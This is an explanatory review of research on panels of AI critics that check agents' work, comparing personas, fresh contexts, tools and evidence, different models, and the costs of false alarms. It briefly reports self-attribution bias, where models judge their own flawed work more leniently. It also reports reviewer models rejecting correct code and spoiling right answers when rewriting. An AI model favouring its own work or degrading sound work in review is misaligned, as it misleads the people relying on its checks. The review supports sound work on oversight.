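In Coburn and colleagues' medical panel, five specialist agents found 60.7% of the expected diagnoses, compared with 53.1% for one plain answer and 53.7% for a vote among 35 plain answers. But the specialists also discussed the case over several rounds and combined their lists differently. Without a panel of five identical agents that went through the same rounds, it's hard to say how much the roles contributed. Since changing the persona barely changed the correlation between errors, the discussion and the way the lists were combined probably account for much of the improvement.

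A prompt may make critics differ more when it changes the question they answer than when it only gives them a role. In *Diverse LLMs or Diverse Question Interpretations?* (2025), one model wrote several interpretations of a yes-or-no question, answered each one and took a vote. This often beat a vote among different models that all answered the same interpretation. Suppose a user asks an agent to "remove inactive customers" from a database. One critic could check the work assuming this means deleting the records, and another assuming it means hiding them. They would examine different behaviour in the program, which two critics called "database expert" and "privacy lawyer" might never do.

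### A fresh context

*Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested whether a critic does better without the conversation that produced the work. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote ten programs, ten tutorials and ten presentation scripts. Each piece contained five planted errors, for a total of 150. The same model then reviewed each piece three times in each of four ways.

| Type of review | What the critic saw | Planted errors found | Findings that matched a planted error | F1 |
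|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh context | The work | 27.1% | 31.5% | 28.6% |
| Same session | The whole conversation | 28.3% | 26.2% | 27.1% |
| Fresh context with the request | The original request and the work | 21.8% | 27.4% | 23.8% |
| Second review in the same session | The conversation and the first review | 22.7% | 21.0% | 21.7% |

F1 combines the two percentages before it into one score that is high only when both are high. The fresh-context review was clearly better than a second review in the same session. It was not significantly better than a single same-session review, though the first version of the paper reported that it was.

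Song corrected that result for two reasons. The original test used only the first of three runs, in which the fresh-context reviews had an F1 of 37.2%, against 25.0% and 23.7% in the other two. Song also excluded one run of the same-session reviews because 92% of its findings appeared word for word in the script that wrote the results file, so they may not have been the model's real output. With that run included, the fresh-context reviews would have been significantly better.

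Giving a critic a fresh context probably helps somewhat, because it removes cues that the model did the work itself. According to *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026), a model judges the same action differently when the context implies that the model took it, and the bias is largest for incorrect code and harmful actions. Without those cues, a critic may be more willing to object, but it may still miss the same kinds of errors.

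Song's follow-up study, *When Does a Second Model Help?*, supports that distinction. On average, a fresh-context review and a same-session review had 59.9% of their findings in common, while two fresh-context reviews had 52.2% in common. Removing the conversation therefore did not appear to change which errors the model found. A fresh context is an easy precaution against a model's bias toward its own work, but fresh copies of one model still tend to miss the same kinds of errors.

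### Different evidence and tools

In all the reviews so far, the critics could only read. *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where that limit matters. An agent had to make Django, a framework for building websites, reject any value other than true or false in a certain type of search. Its patch (its proposed change to the code) checked whether the value was in the list (True, False), but Python treats the number 1 as equal to True, so the program still accepted 1. A critic that forgets this rule will approve the patch whether its prompt calls it a security engineer or a sceptic, but it will see the mistake if it runs the program with the number 1.

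Some errors may be almost impossible to find by reading. Suppose a draft contains 100 errors and 30 of them show up only when someone runs the code. However many critics read the draft, together they can find at most 70. If they have already found 60, another reader can add at most 10. A critic that runs the code and finds half of the other 30 adds 15, even if it finds nothing else.

Guo and colleagues tested how much a reviewer's evidence matters by keeping the reviewer the same and changing what it received. Their main set contained 154 attempts by GPT-5.4 to fix problems in real Python projects, of which 101 were defective, most often because something was missing. On a small pilot set, Llama 3.1 8B saw only the patches and accepted all nine that left out required behaviour. In another condition, reviewers also received an unchecked, organised summary of the changes, the requirements and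 the possible gaps. With it, GPT-4.1 caught 91% of the defective attempts in the pilot set but also rejected 86% of the acceptable ones, so it rejected more work without becoming much better at telling good work from bad.

On the 122 remaining attempts, five of the six reviewers caught more defects and rejected fewer acceptable attempts with results from the projects' official tests than with the unchecked summary. Two of them judged every attempt correctly. This is an upper limit because the same tests defined which attempts counted as correct, so the reviewers were almost given the answer.

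In practice, an agent has to write its own tests. The researchers had a model generate some and kept only those that failed before the patch, since a test that already passed couldn't show whether the patch had fixed anything. A process that combined these tests with automatic error checks, and sent unresolved cases to a reviewer, caught 76% of defects but rejected 66% of acceptable attempts. Most of the wrong rejections came from the unresolved cases, so a tool helps only to the extent that its checks can settle whether an attempt is acceptable.

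Other results on tests are mixed. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) cites an experiment in which telling two AI judges that all the tests had passed made no significant difference to their verdicts. That seems reasonable if the judges couldn't tell what the tests covered. The paper also cites evidence that a model's own tests can reject correct programs.

A written specification is another kind of evidence. In *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code* (2026), models wrote tests for programs with or without the specification. When a program passed all the tests based on the specification, it was usually right. When it passed all the tests written without it, it was right about half the time. The specification helped with errors such as a missing validation rule, which a tester can hardly notice without knowing the rule. On eight tasks where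 the difficulty lay in the algorithm, the benefit could not be measured because none of the 45 valid programs had a natural bug.

By contrast, Song's reviewers gained nothing from seeing the original request. GPT-5.4 had an F1 of 32.3% with it and 32.1% without it, and two Gemini models scored two to three points higher without it, though Song did not test whether those differences were due to chance. A possible explanation is that the requests listed few rules to check the work against, so they added text but little evidence.

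These studies show how evidence affects the quality of one critic, but not whether it makes critics miss different things. The closest experiment on that question comes from forecasting. In *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts*, Li, Tao and colleagues (2026) gave each agent in a group some shared evidence and some private evidence that the others could learn about only through discussion. They showed mathematically that dividing the evidence this way reduces the correlation between the agents' errors. In their experiments, removing the private evidence eliminated most of the benefit of discussion, and agents that all had the same evidence tended to follow one another.

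A review panel could copy this arrangement, for example by giving every critic the draft and the specification, and also giving one the test results, another the users' bug reports and a third the sources the draft cites. The shared documents are important because a critic with too little context raises false alarms, like the reported crash in GitHub's example.

Nobody seems to have run the most useful experiment, which would compare two panels built from one model. The critics would differ only in their personas on one panel and only in their tools or evidence on the other. Researchers would record which planted errors each critic missed. Ferreira and colleagues list differences in tools and information among the things they did not test. For now, the argument that tools make critics differ more than wording does rests on how tools work and on results from related tasks. It is still strong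 for errors like the one in Django, where running the code gives the critic a fact it didn't have.

### Another model

The follow-up study, *When Does a Second Model Help?*, had three outside models review the same 30 pieces of work. Together with the earlier reviews, this made 900 sessions. The study mainly compares pairs of reviews, all done in fresh contexts without the original request.

| Pair of reviews | Planted errors found | On the 29 pieces with no failed GPT-5.4 review |
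|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 twice | 64 of 150 (42.7%) | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | 85 of 150 (56.7%) | 82 of 145 (56.6%) |
| GPT-5.4 twice | – | 76 of 145 (52.4%) |

The mixed pair found 14 points more than two Opus reviews, with a 95% interval of 7 to 22 points. It found only 4 points more than two GPT-5.4 reviews, with an interval from −2 to 10, so that difference could be chance. The mixed pair may have beaten the Opus pair because its members differed from each other, or because GPT-5.4 was the better reviewer.

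The individual results suggest that the quality of each review explains a good part of the gain. GPT-5.4 alone found 64 errors, as many as the two Opus reviews together. The three Opus runs found 56, 37 and 29. These totals imply that both pairs included the best Opus run, and that the second review found at most 37 errors in the Opus pair but 64 in the mixed pair.

There is also some sign of a real difference between models. Opus and GPT-5.4 reviews shared 46.1% of their findings on average, compared with 52.2% for two Opus reviews and 59.3% for two GPT-5.4 reviews. Opus had the higher F1 on programs (40.7% vs. 37.2%), but GPT-5.4 had a much higher F1 on tutorials (42.1% vs. 24.5%). Opus and the lightweight Gemini 2.5 Flash had the smallest overlap, 36.5%, but Flash also found the fewest planted errors, which by itself lowers the overlap. Adding Gemini 2.5 Pro as a third reviewer to the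 mixed pair raised coverage by only 1.3 points.

The data have several problems besides the excluded run:

- The records of the Opus reviews contain no raw output. Another session of the model transcribed them, so nobody can check them against what the reviewer wrote.
- Song also excluded 14 failed calls to outside models. The results therefore describe reviews that worked, and a developer would also have to deal with the failures.
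- A program decided which findings matched which planted errors, and nobody checked its decisions by hand. It gave credit for the right line number even if the finding described a different problem.
- The program also compared keywords with an answer key in Korean, but 20 of the 30 Opus reviews in the first run were in English. It may have missed some of their correct findings.

Song also ran the comparison on public data from an earlier benchmark. Replacing one of two same-model reviews with another model's review raised the share of faulty answers caught by 0.5 percentage points, with an interval from −1.2 to 2.2. The benchmark used much older models, which only had to judge whether an answer contained an error, so this result neither confirms nor contradicts the main one.

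A smaller test in the same study compared changing the role with changing the model. Three models from different families each reviewed two code libraries for security problems, once as an attacker, once as a defender and once as an architect. Reviews by the same model in different roles shared 22.8% of their findings, while reviews by different models in the same role shared 15.2%. This fits the idea that changing the model affects the findings more than changing the role, but nobody checked whether the findings were real, and models raising different false alarms would also lower the overlap. No model repeated a review in the same role, so it is unclear how much of the difference between roles was random.

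Ferreira and colleagues' experiment separates quality from variety more cleanly, though it again used questions rather than reviews. They tested 80 trios of different models and found that accuracy depended on the strength of the members: 93.7% for three strong models, 87.0% for three middling ones and 75.6% for three weak ones. After accounting for strength, they found no further benefit from using more model families. Mixing did help some weaker teams. In 19 team-task combinations, a weak or middling team beat its best member by at least ten points, but a plain vote among the same models, without discussion, did even better in those cases.

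Even a weaker outside critic may sometimes help. In one of Wang and colleagues' tests on graduate-level science questions, Mixtral 8x22b wrote the answers. When it also filled every reviewing role, 44.0% of the final answers were right, compared with 46.4% when the weaker GPT-3.5 did all the reviewing and merging. But accuracy was only 41.7% when GPT-3.5 reviewed and Mixtral merged the reviews, so the 2.4-point gain may well be noise.

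Different models may also make discussion more useful. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, describes a study in which discussion improved the accuracy of groups of different models but not of groups of copies of one model. The study didn't measure whether the different models made different errors, so it doesn't show why only the mixed groups improved.

Developers can combine another model with a tool. *RTLReviewBench* (2026), a test of AI reviewers on code for computer chips, recommends using different models, or settling disagreements by simulating the chip, rather than asking one model repeatedly. A simulation doesn't reproduce the models' misconceptions about how the code behaves, but it can settle a disagreement only if someone chooses inputs that trigger the fault.

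## Which perspectives should a panel cover?

A developer has to decide what each critic should look for before choosing models, because even two excellent critics are little use if neither checks the assumption that turns out to be wrong.

Suppose a retail chain asks an agent for advice about its weakest shop and gives it three years of sales records. The agent predicts sales of £500,000 next year, less than the £540,000 the shop needs to break even. It attributes the decline to a rival that opened nearby and recommends closing the shop. A developer could use four starting points to decide which perspectives a panel reviewing this plan should cover.

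| Starting point | Possible seats for the shop plan | What it is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of error the work can contain | Arithmetic, missing data, faulty statistics | Kinds of error that nobody has recorded before |
| Assumptions the work rests on | Complete data, a stable trend | Assumptions that nobody noticed |
| People who use the plan or feel its effects | Finance director, shop manager, staff, customers | Technical errors that none of them would spot |
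| Written principles | Employment law, the chain's policy on closures | Anything the rules leave out |

A list of error types suits an organisation that does similar work repeatedly and records its mistakes. Written principles are quick to turn into panel seats because someone has already decided what matters. Constitutional AI used them for self-criticism, and *Development of Automated Software Design Document Review Methods Using Large Language Models* (2025) describes 11 perspectives that researchers drew up with experienced project managers, using a Fujitsu development standard. The researchers sorted these by whether a reviewer needs more than one document. Assumptions take more effort because the developer has to make a new list for each piece of work, but they are the most closely connected to the conclusion, and the recommendation may be wrong if one of them is false.

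### Reading as a tester, designer or user

Software engineers have used human reviewers to test seats based on people and seats based on error types. In perspective-based reading, reviewers check a requirements document, which sets out what a planned program must do, from the viewpoints of people who will later rely on the document. One reviews as a tester and designs tests for every requirement, another as a designer who drafts a high-level design, and another as a user who writes a manual. A tester who can't work out what result a test should give has found a gap in the document.

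*The Empirical Investigation of Perspective-Based Reading* (Basili, Green and colleagues, 1996) tested the method with NASA software developers, 12 in 1994 and 14 in 1995. The developers first used their usual method to review documents with planted defects, then learned one of the three perspectives and used it on other documents. Some documents described everyday systems (a cash machine and a parking garage), and others came from NASA's flight software. Each developer worked alone, and the researchers pooled the findings to simulate teams of three.

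| Run and documents | Defects found by teams using their usual method | Defects found by teams with three perspectives | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1994, everyday systems | 44.3% | 52.9% | 0.066 |
| 1994, NASA software | 30.1% | 31.3% | 0.434 |
| 1995, everyday systems | 48.2% | 62.4% | 0.0007 |
| 1995, NASA software | 79.3% | 85.3% | 0.039 |

The p-value is the probability of a result at least this favourable if the method made no difference. Both 1995 results are statistically significant, but they don't show that reviewers with different perspectives found different defects, because individual reviewers also improved. On the everyday systems in 1995, the average reviewer found 24.6% of the defects with the usual method and 32.1% with a perspective. If reviewers missed defects independently, that improvement alone would raise a team's coverage by about 11.5 points. The teams gained 14.2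 points, so most of the gain may have come from individuals reading better. Practice may also have helped, since everyone used the new method second.

In *Are the perspectives really different?*, Regnell, Runeson and Thelin (2000) tested the central assumption that reviewers with different perspectives find different defects. Thirty students, ten for each perspective, reviewed the documents about the cash machine and the parking garage. The three groups did not differ significantly in how many defects they found or in which ones. Of the 48 defects that anyone found, 20 were found by all three groups and only eight by just one. Those counts depend on the number of reviewers, because a defect counts as found by a group if even one member found it. However, the researchers' simulations suggested that 30 students were enough to detect fairly small differences.

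Regnell and colleagues also summarised eight earlier experiments that compared specialised reading with checklists or unguided reading. In some of these, each reviewer looked for one class of defect instead of taking a person's viewpoint. Five experiments favoured specialised reading, two found no advantage and one had mixed results. In the 1995 experiment that first assigned reviewers to defect classes, they found more of the defects they were looking for and about as many of the others. A repeat in Bari with 30 participants found no benefit, even for the targeted defects.

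*What do we know about perspective-based reading?* (Ciolkowski, 2009) combined the experiments on teams and found that perspective-based reading did better than unguided reading but worse than checklists. It also found strong signs of researcher bias. A developer should therefore compare a panel of perspectives with critics that all use one good checklist. The more useful lesson for AI panels may be to give critics tasks. A critic called a "tester" can skim the requirements unless it has to write tests, which requires examining each one closely.

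Basili and colleagues suggested matching the mix of perspectives to the errors a project usually produces. If a team's documents often leave things out, and reading as a user is the best way to notice omissions, more of the panel should read as users.

### Evidence for each seat

The students in Regnell and colleagues' experiment may have found similar defects partly because they all read the same document. *The Elephant-Goldfish Model for software design review* (Farrag, 2026) shows how much a reviewer's evidence can matter. In this model, from Google, a developer works out a design in a long conversation with one AI session (the elephant), and fresh sessions (the goldfish) review the resulting document without seeing the conversation. If the developer asked for commands to expire after 60 seconds but the design gives them five minutes, a goldfish could understand the design perfectly and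 still approve it, because it never saw the request.

Farrag planted nine defects in each of 47 software designs and used AI to help write a drafting conversation for each design. Claude Opus then reviewed the designs with and without the conversation. It also reviewed them without the conversation by following Google's five-stage process, which includes a comprehension test, a technical critique and a check that the design is ready to build.

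| Planted defect | One reviewer with the conversation | One reviewer without it | Five stages without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The design leaves out an agreed decision | 94.8% | 62.4% | 53.9% |
| The design contradicts an agreement | 98.3% | 0.2% | 1.4% |
| The error is visible in the design | 87.5% | 88.4% | 79.4% |

The 0.2% is low because Farrag discarded contradictions that test reviewers had flagged without the conversation. Real designs probably contain some contradictions that a reader could guess. But the conversation also made a large difference to whether reviewers caught omissions, which Farrag had not filtered this way, and it had almost no effect on whether they caught errors visible in the design.

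The five stages took five times as long as one review and found fewer of the planted defects. Some findings disappeared when the process merged its reports, but even the stages' pooled reports did only slightly better than one reviewer. The single reviewer's prompt listed the kinds of defect to look for, which could have been an unfair advantage, but a later version without the list did about as well. AI judges decided which defects each review had found, so the exact percentages are less certain than the large gaps. Adding stages with different aims therefore seems much less useful than giving one critic a document that the others lack.

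### Five critics for the shop

The recommendation to close the shop depends on at least five assumptions. For each one, the table lists a critic, the evidence that critic needs, and an invented example of what the critic might find.

| Assumption | Evidence the critic needs | Finding only this critic would make |
|---|---|---|
| The data are complete | Bank deposits and online orders | The sales records leave out £70,000 of online orders that customers collected from the shop |
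| The trend is stable | Weekly sales for this shop and the chain's other shops | Sales fell for four months and then levelled off, but the forecast extends the fall into next year |
| The agent identified the right cause | Dates of local events, price changes and staff changes | Sales began to fall six weeks before the rival opened, when the council closed the nearby car park |
| The agent read the goal correctly | The whole conversation in which the chain set the task | The chain asked how to keep the shop going until its lease ends, not whether to close it |
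| The plan counts harm to others | Staff contracts and comments from local customers | The shop has the village's only pharmacy counter, and the plan gives no cost for losing it |

The missing online orders could reverse the recommendation on their own. If they continue, they bring the forecast to £570,000, above the break-even point.

Suppose the developer replaces all five critics with one "sceptic" that sees only the plan and the sales records. It might question the trend, doubt that the rival caused the decline, ask whether the records are complete and even mention the staff. But it can't find out that the agent misread the goal, because the plan presents closure as the question the chain asked. The sceptic's many other objections could make the review look thorough even though no critic has checked whether the agent understood the goal.

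Opinions differ somewhat on how narrow a seat should be. *Can AI Review Improve Paper Drafting?* (Wu, 2026) describes a tool with a pool of 200 AI reviewers for computer-architecture papers, combining ten subfields with 20 personas. No persona can fill two seats on a panel, but each reviewer comments on the whole paper instead of a single angle. For the shop, a sensible compromise is to make each critic responsible for checking one assumption but let it report anything else it notices.

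### Assigned and sincere dissent

A sceptic that objects because its prompt tells it to is a devil's advocate. In Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018), the psychologist Charlan Nemeth describes an experiment that compared devil's advocates with people who really disagreed. Groups of four discussed an injury case by computer, and one member argued for much higher compensation than the others. Some participants learned that this was the member's real opinion, and others that the experimenter had assigned the role, but the arguments were identical. Participants who faced a real dissenter later listed thoughts on both sides of the case, while those who faced a devil's advocate listed more thoughts in favour of their original position.

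*Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) found that real dissent also led participants to propose more and better solutions to a management problem. A devil's advocate didn't have this effect, even when everyone knew the advocate believed the assigned position. *Productive conflict in group decision making* (Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey, 2002) found, in an experiment with 201 employees and managers, that real disagreement did more than a devil's advocate to stop groups from looking mainly for information that supported their preferred option.

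Assigned dissent still seems better than none. De Dreu and Weingart (2003) cite a 1990 review by Schwenk in which people exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgements than people who were not. In *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, Valacich and Schwenk (1995) found that groups using a devil's advocate considered more options and chose a better one than groups relying on expert advice. The devil's advocate groups also did better than groups using dialectical inquiry, in which someone argues for a complete counterproposal. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro compared the same two techniques on a planning task. The devil's advocate groups produced better assumptions but took longer, so a devil's advocate may be useful for drawing up the list of assumptions.

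It's unclear how much of this applies to AI. The arguments in Nemeth's experiments were identical, so the difference came from how people reacted to the dissenter, and an author model may react differently. A study by Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006), *Group decision making in hidden profile situations*, seems more relevant. They asked 135 groups of three to choose among four job candidates. Each member had only part of the information, so a group could identify the best candidate only by combining what its members knew. Groups that began by agreeing on a worse candidate almost never found the best one. Groups that began with different preferences succeeded more often, even when nobody had preferred the best candidate at first, mainly because they discussed the case more intensively.

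A developer could try to create sincere disagreement between AI critics by giving one of them the shop's data without the agent's plan and asking for its own recommendation. If that critic recommends keeping the shop open, its disagreement with the plan comes from the data rather than from an instruction to object.

### Disagreements about values

The critics could agree on every fact about the shop and still disagree about closing it. One might give more weight to the chain's losses and another to customers who would have to travel for their medicines. A list of planted errors can't settle this, and a majority vote would only show which priorities are most common on the panel.

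Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, proposed a way to make the choice of values explicit. They applied it to classifiers that decide whether online comments are toxic, which people often disagree about. A standard classifier learns the majority's view. Jury learning works differently:

1. The system learns from past ratings how each individual rater would judge a new comment.
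2. The designer allocates the seats on a jury, for instance six women and six men, with a chosen mix of races and political views.
3. The system draws raters who fit those seats, predicts their ratings and averages them. It repeats this with 100 juries and uses the median result.

Eighteen moderators from online communities designed juries of 12, and the researchers could analyse 16 of these juries. Compared with the raters behind the standard classifier, the juries had 2.9 times the share of non-white members and 31.5 times the share of non-binary members. On average, the choice of jurors changed 13.6% of decisions from toxic to non-toxic or the reverse. Raters disagreed 46.4% of the time about the comments whose classification changed, compared with 37.2% for the others. These results don't show that the new decisions were better.

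Gordon and colleagues modelled individuals because a single voice for each group would hide disagreements within the group. They also warned that a designer could pick a biased jury, by accident or on purpose, and recommended publishing the jury's composition. For the shop, the developer would have to say how many seats go to owners, staff and customers, and defend that choice.

### Can a model speak for a group?

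Jury learning needs many ratings from real people. It's much cheaper to tell a general model to answer as a pensioner or a shop worker, but the model may misstate what those people think. *Mind the Gaps* (2026) describes two ways this happens. In misportrayal, the model portrays a group as outsiders see it instead of as its members see themselves. In flattening, it makes everyone in the group sound alike.

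Several recent studies support this objection:

- *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) tested five models playing members of demographic groups. The opinions that two of them gave were further from the real groups' opinions than a random baseline was.
- *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) compared a model's answers with public survey results. Replacing the entire demographic identity in the prompt moved the answers by less than 2% of their error, and not reliably towards the new group's real answers. Attributes based on race were the weakest.
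- *Veracity labels flip the emotional tone of language models* (2026) cites research in which models sometimes replaced the opinion they were supposed to express with a stereotype of the persona's group. A critic playing a pensioner who wants the shop to close might therefore argue for keeping it open.

The best evidence on the other side comes from Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Fallback to Frontline*. They asked people and models to estimate what percentage of women, men or non-binary people would find a comment toxic. At least 50 members of each group had given their own rating of each comment, and these ratings served as the correct answers. A single estimate from a GPT model was more accurate than a single person's estimate, even when that person belonged to the group. When the group was women, the model's estimate was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's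 own ratings.

This is less surprising given that one person's opinion is a poor guide to a group's average. Suppose 60% of a group finds a comment toxic. One member's answer counts as either 100% or 0%, so its average squared error is 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6², or 0.24. Averaging four members' answers reduces the average squared error to 0.06. A model that guesses 85% has about the same squared error, even though it is off by 25 points.

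The two sets of results can both be true. A model that can predict which comments most people find offensive will estimate almost any group's ratings fairly well, even if it can barely predict how the groups differ. Amin and colleagues found that people still had an advantage in one test that separated sensitivity to a particular group from general skill at rating. They also recommend relying on people for rare or very specific groups, and wherever taking part matters in itself. A group gets its own seat on a panel because its views may differ from everyone else's, so a model's skill at estimating averages is only limited reassurance.

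Models are also poor substitutes for people who have to reach a compromise. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) used 336 cases in which two experts first disagreed about how to label a statement and later agreed. Two copies of GPT-4o, each starting from a different expert's label, debated for up to ten rounds. They reached the experts' eventual answer in 52.1% of cases without personas and 47.6% with them.

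AI can instead pass on what real people think. *Amplifying Minority Voices* (2025) describes a group chat in which members reluctant to disagree openly can privately message an AI devil's advocate, which rephrases their objections for the group. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) describes both an AI that produces its own counterarguments and one that paraphrases anonymous comments from junior employees as if they were its own opinion. The paraphrasing protects the employees, but it also hides whose view the group is hearing, which Gordon and colleagues wanted designers to make public. For the shop, the critic responsible for harm to others could receive real comments from staff and customers and state which group each objection came from, without naming anyone.

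## How much reviewer quality is breadth worth?

A critic that covers a perspective nobody else covers can still make the work worse, because someone has to deal with everything it reports. It earns its seat only if the errors that it alone finds are worth more than the trouble it causes:

value of a seat = (U × g) − (F × c) − (S × h) − r

- U is the number of real errors that only this critic finds, and g is what fixing one is worth.
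- F is the number of false alarms it adds, and c is the cost of checking one.
- S is the number of sound passages that the author model breaks because it believes a false alarm, and h is the harm from each.
- r is the cost of running the critic.

Suppose a panel already finds 60 of the 100 errors in a draft and has room for one more critic. Fixing an error is worth £100, and checking a false alarm costs £10. The author model acts on one false alarm in ten and breaks a passage, which does £100 of harm.

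| | Strong but redundant critic | Weak but different critic |
|---|---|---|
| Errors it finds | 65 | 30 |
| Errors that only it finds | 8 (£800) | 18 (£1,800) |
| False alarms it adds | 10 (−£100) | 30 (−£300) |
| Sound passages broken | 1 (−£100) | 3 (−£300) |
| Running cost | −£50 | −£10 |
| Value of the seat | £550 | £1,190 |

The weak critic finds fewer than half as many errors but is worth more than twice as much. If the author model instead acts on half of the false alarms, it breaks five passages because of the strong critic and 15 because of the weak one, which reduces the strong critic's value to £150 and the weak critic's to −£10. So how much reviewer quality is worth giving up for breadth depends heavily on how well the author model, or whoever handles the findings, can recognise a false alarm.

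A developer can estimate U and F by running the panel with and without the candidate on planted errors and sound items. g and h are matters of judgement. Catching an error might justify hundreds of false alarms in a dosage plan but fewer than ten in a draft email.

### Critics that rewrite the work

Some critics return a corrected version instead of a list of findings, so a false alarm goes straight into the work. The result then follows from a simple identity:

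final correct = original correct + repairs − spoiled answers

Repairs are wrong answers that the critic corrects, and spoiled answers are right ones that it makes wrong. *Who Should Verify?* (Bui and Mai, 2026) shows how much spoiled answers can matter. Anthropic's Haiku-5-5 answered 1,000 multiple-choice questions and justified its answers. Two other models then read each answer and replaced it with their own.

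| | Haiku-4-5 as reviewer | GPT-5.4-mini as reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Right when answering alone | 803 | 803 |
| Right in the original draft | 786 | 786 |
| Repairs | 98 | 93 |
| Spoiled answers | 122 | 66 |
| Right after the review | 762 | 813 |

The two reviewers had identical solo scores and made almost the same number of repairs, but their final counts of right answers differed by 51. Haiku-4-5's review reduced the number of right answers by 24. Haiku-4-5 also did worse after reading the draft than it had alone.

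The identity also shows why a good draft needs critics that rarely spoil right answers. Haiku-4-5 repaired 46% of the wrong answers and spoiled 16% of the right ones. At those rates, it would improve a draft only if less than 75% of the answers were right, and 78.6% of the answers in this draft were. For GPT-5.4-mini, which repaired 43% and spoiled 8%, the threshold is 84%. These thresholds are rough, since the errors in a better draft would probably be harder to repair. Models also often disagree about the questions used here, so reviewers may change fewer answers in ordinary work.

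Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, found a similar pattern in programming. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each wrote solutions to 116 medium and hard competition problems. Each model then reviewed both sets of solutions and returned a final program, without being able to run the code.

| Author model | Reviewer | Passed before review | Repairs | Spoiled | Passed after review |
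|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 83 (71.6%) | 26 | 5 | 104 (89.7%) |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 83 (71.6%) | 21 | 6 | 98 (84.5%) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 106 (91.4%) | 3 | 3 | 106 (91.4%) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 106 (91.4%) | 3 | 13 | 96 (82.8%) |

Both outside reviewers were equally "different" from the author model, but one raised the pass rate by 18 points and the other lowered it by nine, probably because Claude was the better programmer on these problems. If so, Claude was more useful as the author than as a reviewer. Claude alone passed 106 problems at about $0.23 each, while GPT-5.5 with Claude as its reviewer passed 104 at $0.44. A developer should therefore check whether a strong model would do better as the author before adding it as a critic.

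The evidence for harm is weaker than the evidence for benefit. The nine-point drop is only just statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.046), and the direct comparison between the two mixed pairs is not significant (p = 0.14). At least one of Claude's repairs also involved no programming and only removed formatting marks that had stopped the test program from reading the solution.

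From the cases they read, Xiang and colleagues suggest that reviewers tend to help when they edit a program and do harm when they rewrite it. In one repair, a reviewer restored some missing values and kept the rest of the program. In one failure, GPT-5.5 replaced a working method for finding a moving median with one that failed the tests. Xiang and colleagues didn't count how often this happened across all the reviews. Their instructions allowed a reviewer to return the original program, but only as its final answer. They suggest having the reviewer decide first whether to intervene.

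### Why critics reject sound work

Critics that only give verdicts make the same kind of mistake. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) gave five models more than 700 programming tasks, each with one correct program and one faulty one. The models had to say whether each program met its written requirement. On the HumanEval tasks, GPT-4o rejected 26.2% of the correct programs when it only had to answer yes or no, and 73.2% when it also had to explain a rejection and propose a fix. But the share of faulty programs it accepted fell from 2.4% to zero.

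The effect was smaller for the other models, and Mistral Small rejected fewer correct programs when it had to explain its answers but not fix anything. These models are old by late 2026, so the percentages probably don't describe current critics. The result still matters for panels because a critic always has to explain the problems it reports and often has to suggest fixes. A developer who adds "explain every problem and correct it" to a prompt may make the critic harsher without making it more discerning.

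The stated reason for 48% of the wrongful rejections was faulty program logic. For another 14% it was breaking a requirement that was not stated in the task, and for 13% it was a boundary error, such as "less than" where the program needed "less than or equal to". Complaints about style and speed were rare. Most of these false alarms would look like serious findings to an author model.

A critic from another developer may raise false alarms of its own. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, outside models produced 1,995 findings that matched no planted error. A keyword search linked 187 of them to gaps in the reviewer's knowledge, and 136 of those were claims that some tool or feature didn't exist. Nobody checked this classification by hand, but the pattern is plausible because a model whose training ended earlier may not have been trained on a recent feature that the author model used correctly.

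### Mixing strong models with weak ones

The same trade-off appears in a mixture of agents, where several models each answer a question and another model combines their answers. *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* (2024) reported that using several different models consistently beat sampling one model repeatedly.

In *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) got the opposite result when they repeatedly sampled the strongest model. They used AlpacaEval 2.0, where an AI judge compares each answer with a reference answer from GPT-4. Answers combined from six samples of the strongest model won 65.7% of the comparisons, while answers combined from one sample of each of six models won 59.1%. On their own, the six models won between 25.4% and 53.1%, so the mixture replaced most of the best model's answers with much worse ones. Li and colleagues suspect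 that the earlier comparison used a weaker model for the repeated answers.

They also tried about 70 mixtures on each of three sets of questions, varying the models and the temperature. An increase of one standard deviation in the members' average accuracy was associated with gains of 2.6, 4.5 and 4.7 points on the three sets, and the same increase in diversity with gains of 1.8, 1.4 and 2.8 points. Diversity helped on all three sets, but a developer who gives up much accuracy for it will usually end up with a worse result.

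In one test, Li and colleagues combined 30 answers from a single model. Adding answers from an equally accurate second model raised accuracy by about two points, but adding answers from a model that was five points weaker lowered it by more than 1.5. Mixing models gained only 0.35 points on a test that covered three subjects and had a specialist model for each. That comparison assumes the developer doesn't know which subject a question belongs to. Repeatedly sampling the right specialist for each subject did better than any mixture.

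*M3MAD-Bench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared mixed and single-model teams in three styles of debate, where models read one another's answers before the team settles on a final one. The models were small, with seven or eight billion parameters each.

| Questions and style of debate | Worst single-model team | Mixed team | Best single-model team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text, open discussion | 63.6% | 72.9% | 72.9% |
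| Text, one side must disagree | 45.9% | 62.4% | 66.2% |
| Text, different reasoning methods | 54.1% | 66.3% | 67.0% |
| Images, open discussion | 29.3% | 61.9% | 62.6% |
| Images, one side must disagree | 27.3% | 49.6% | 46.0% |
| Images, different reasoning methods | 26.3% | 58.3% | 63.2% |

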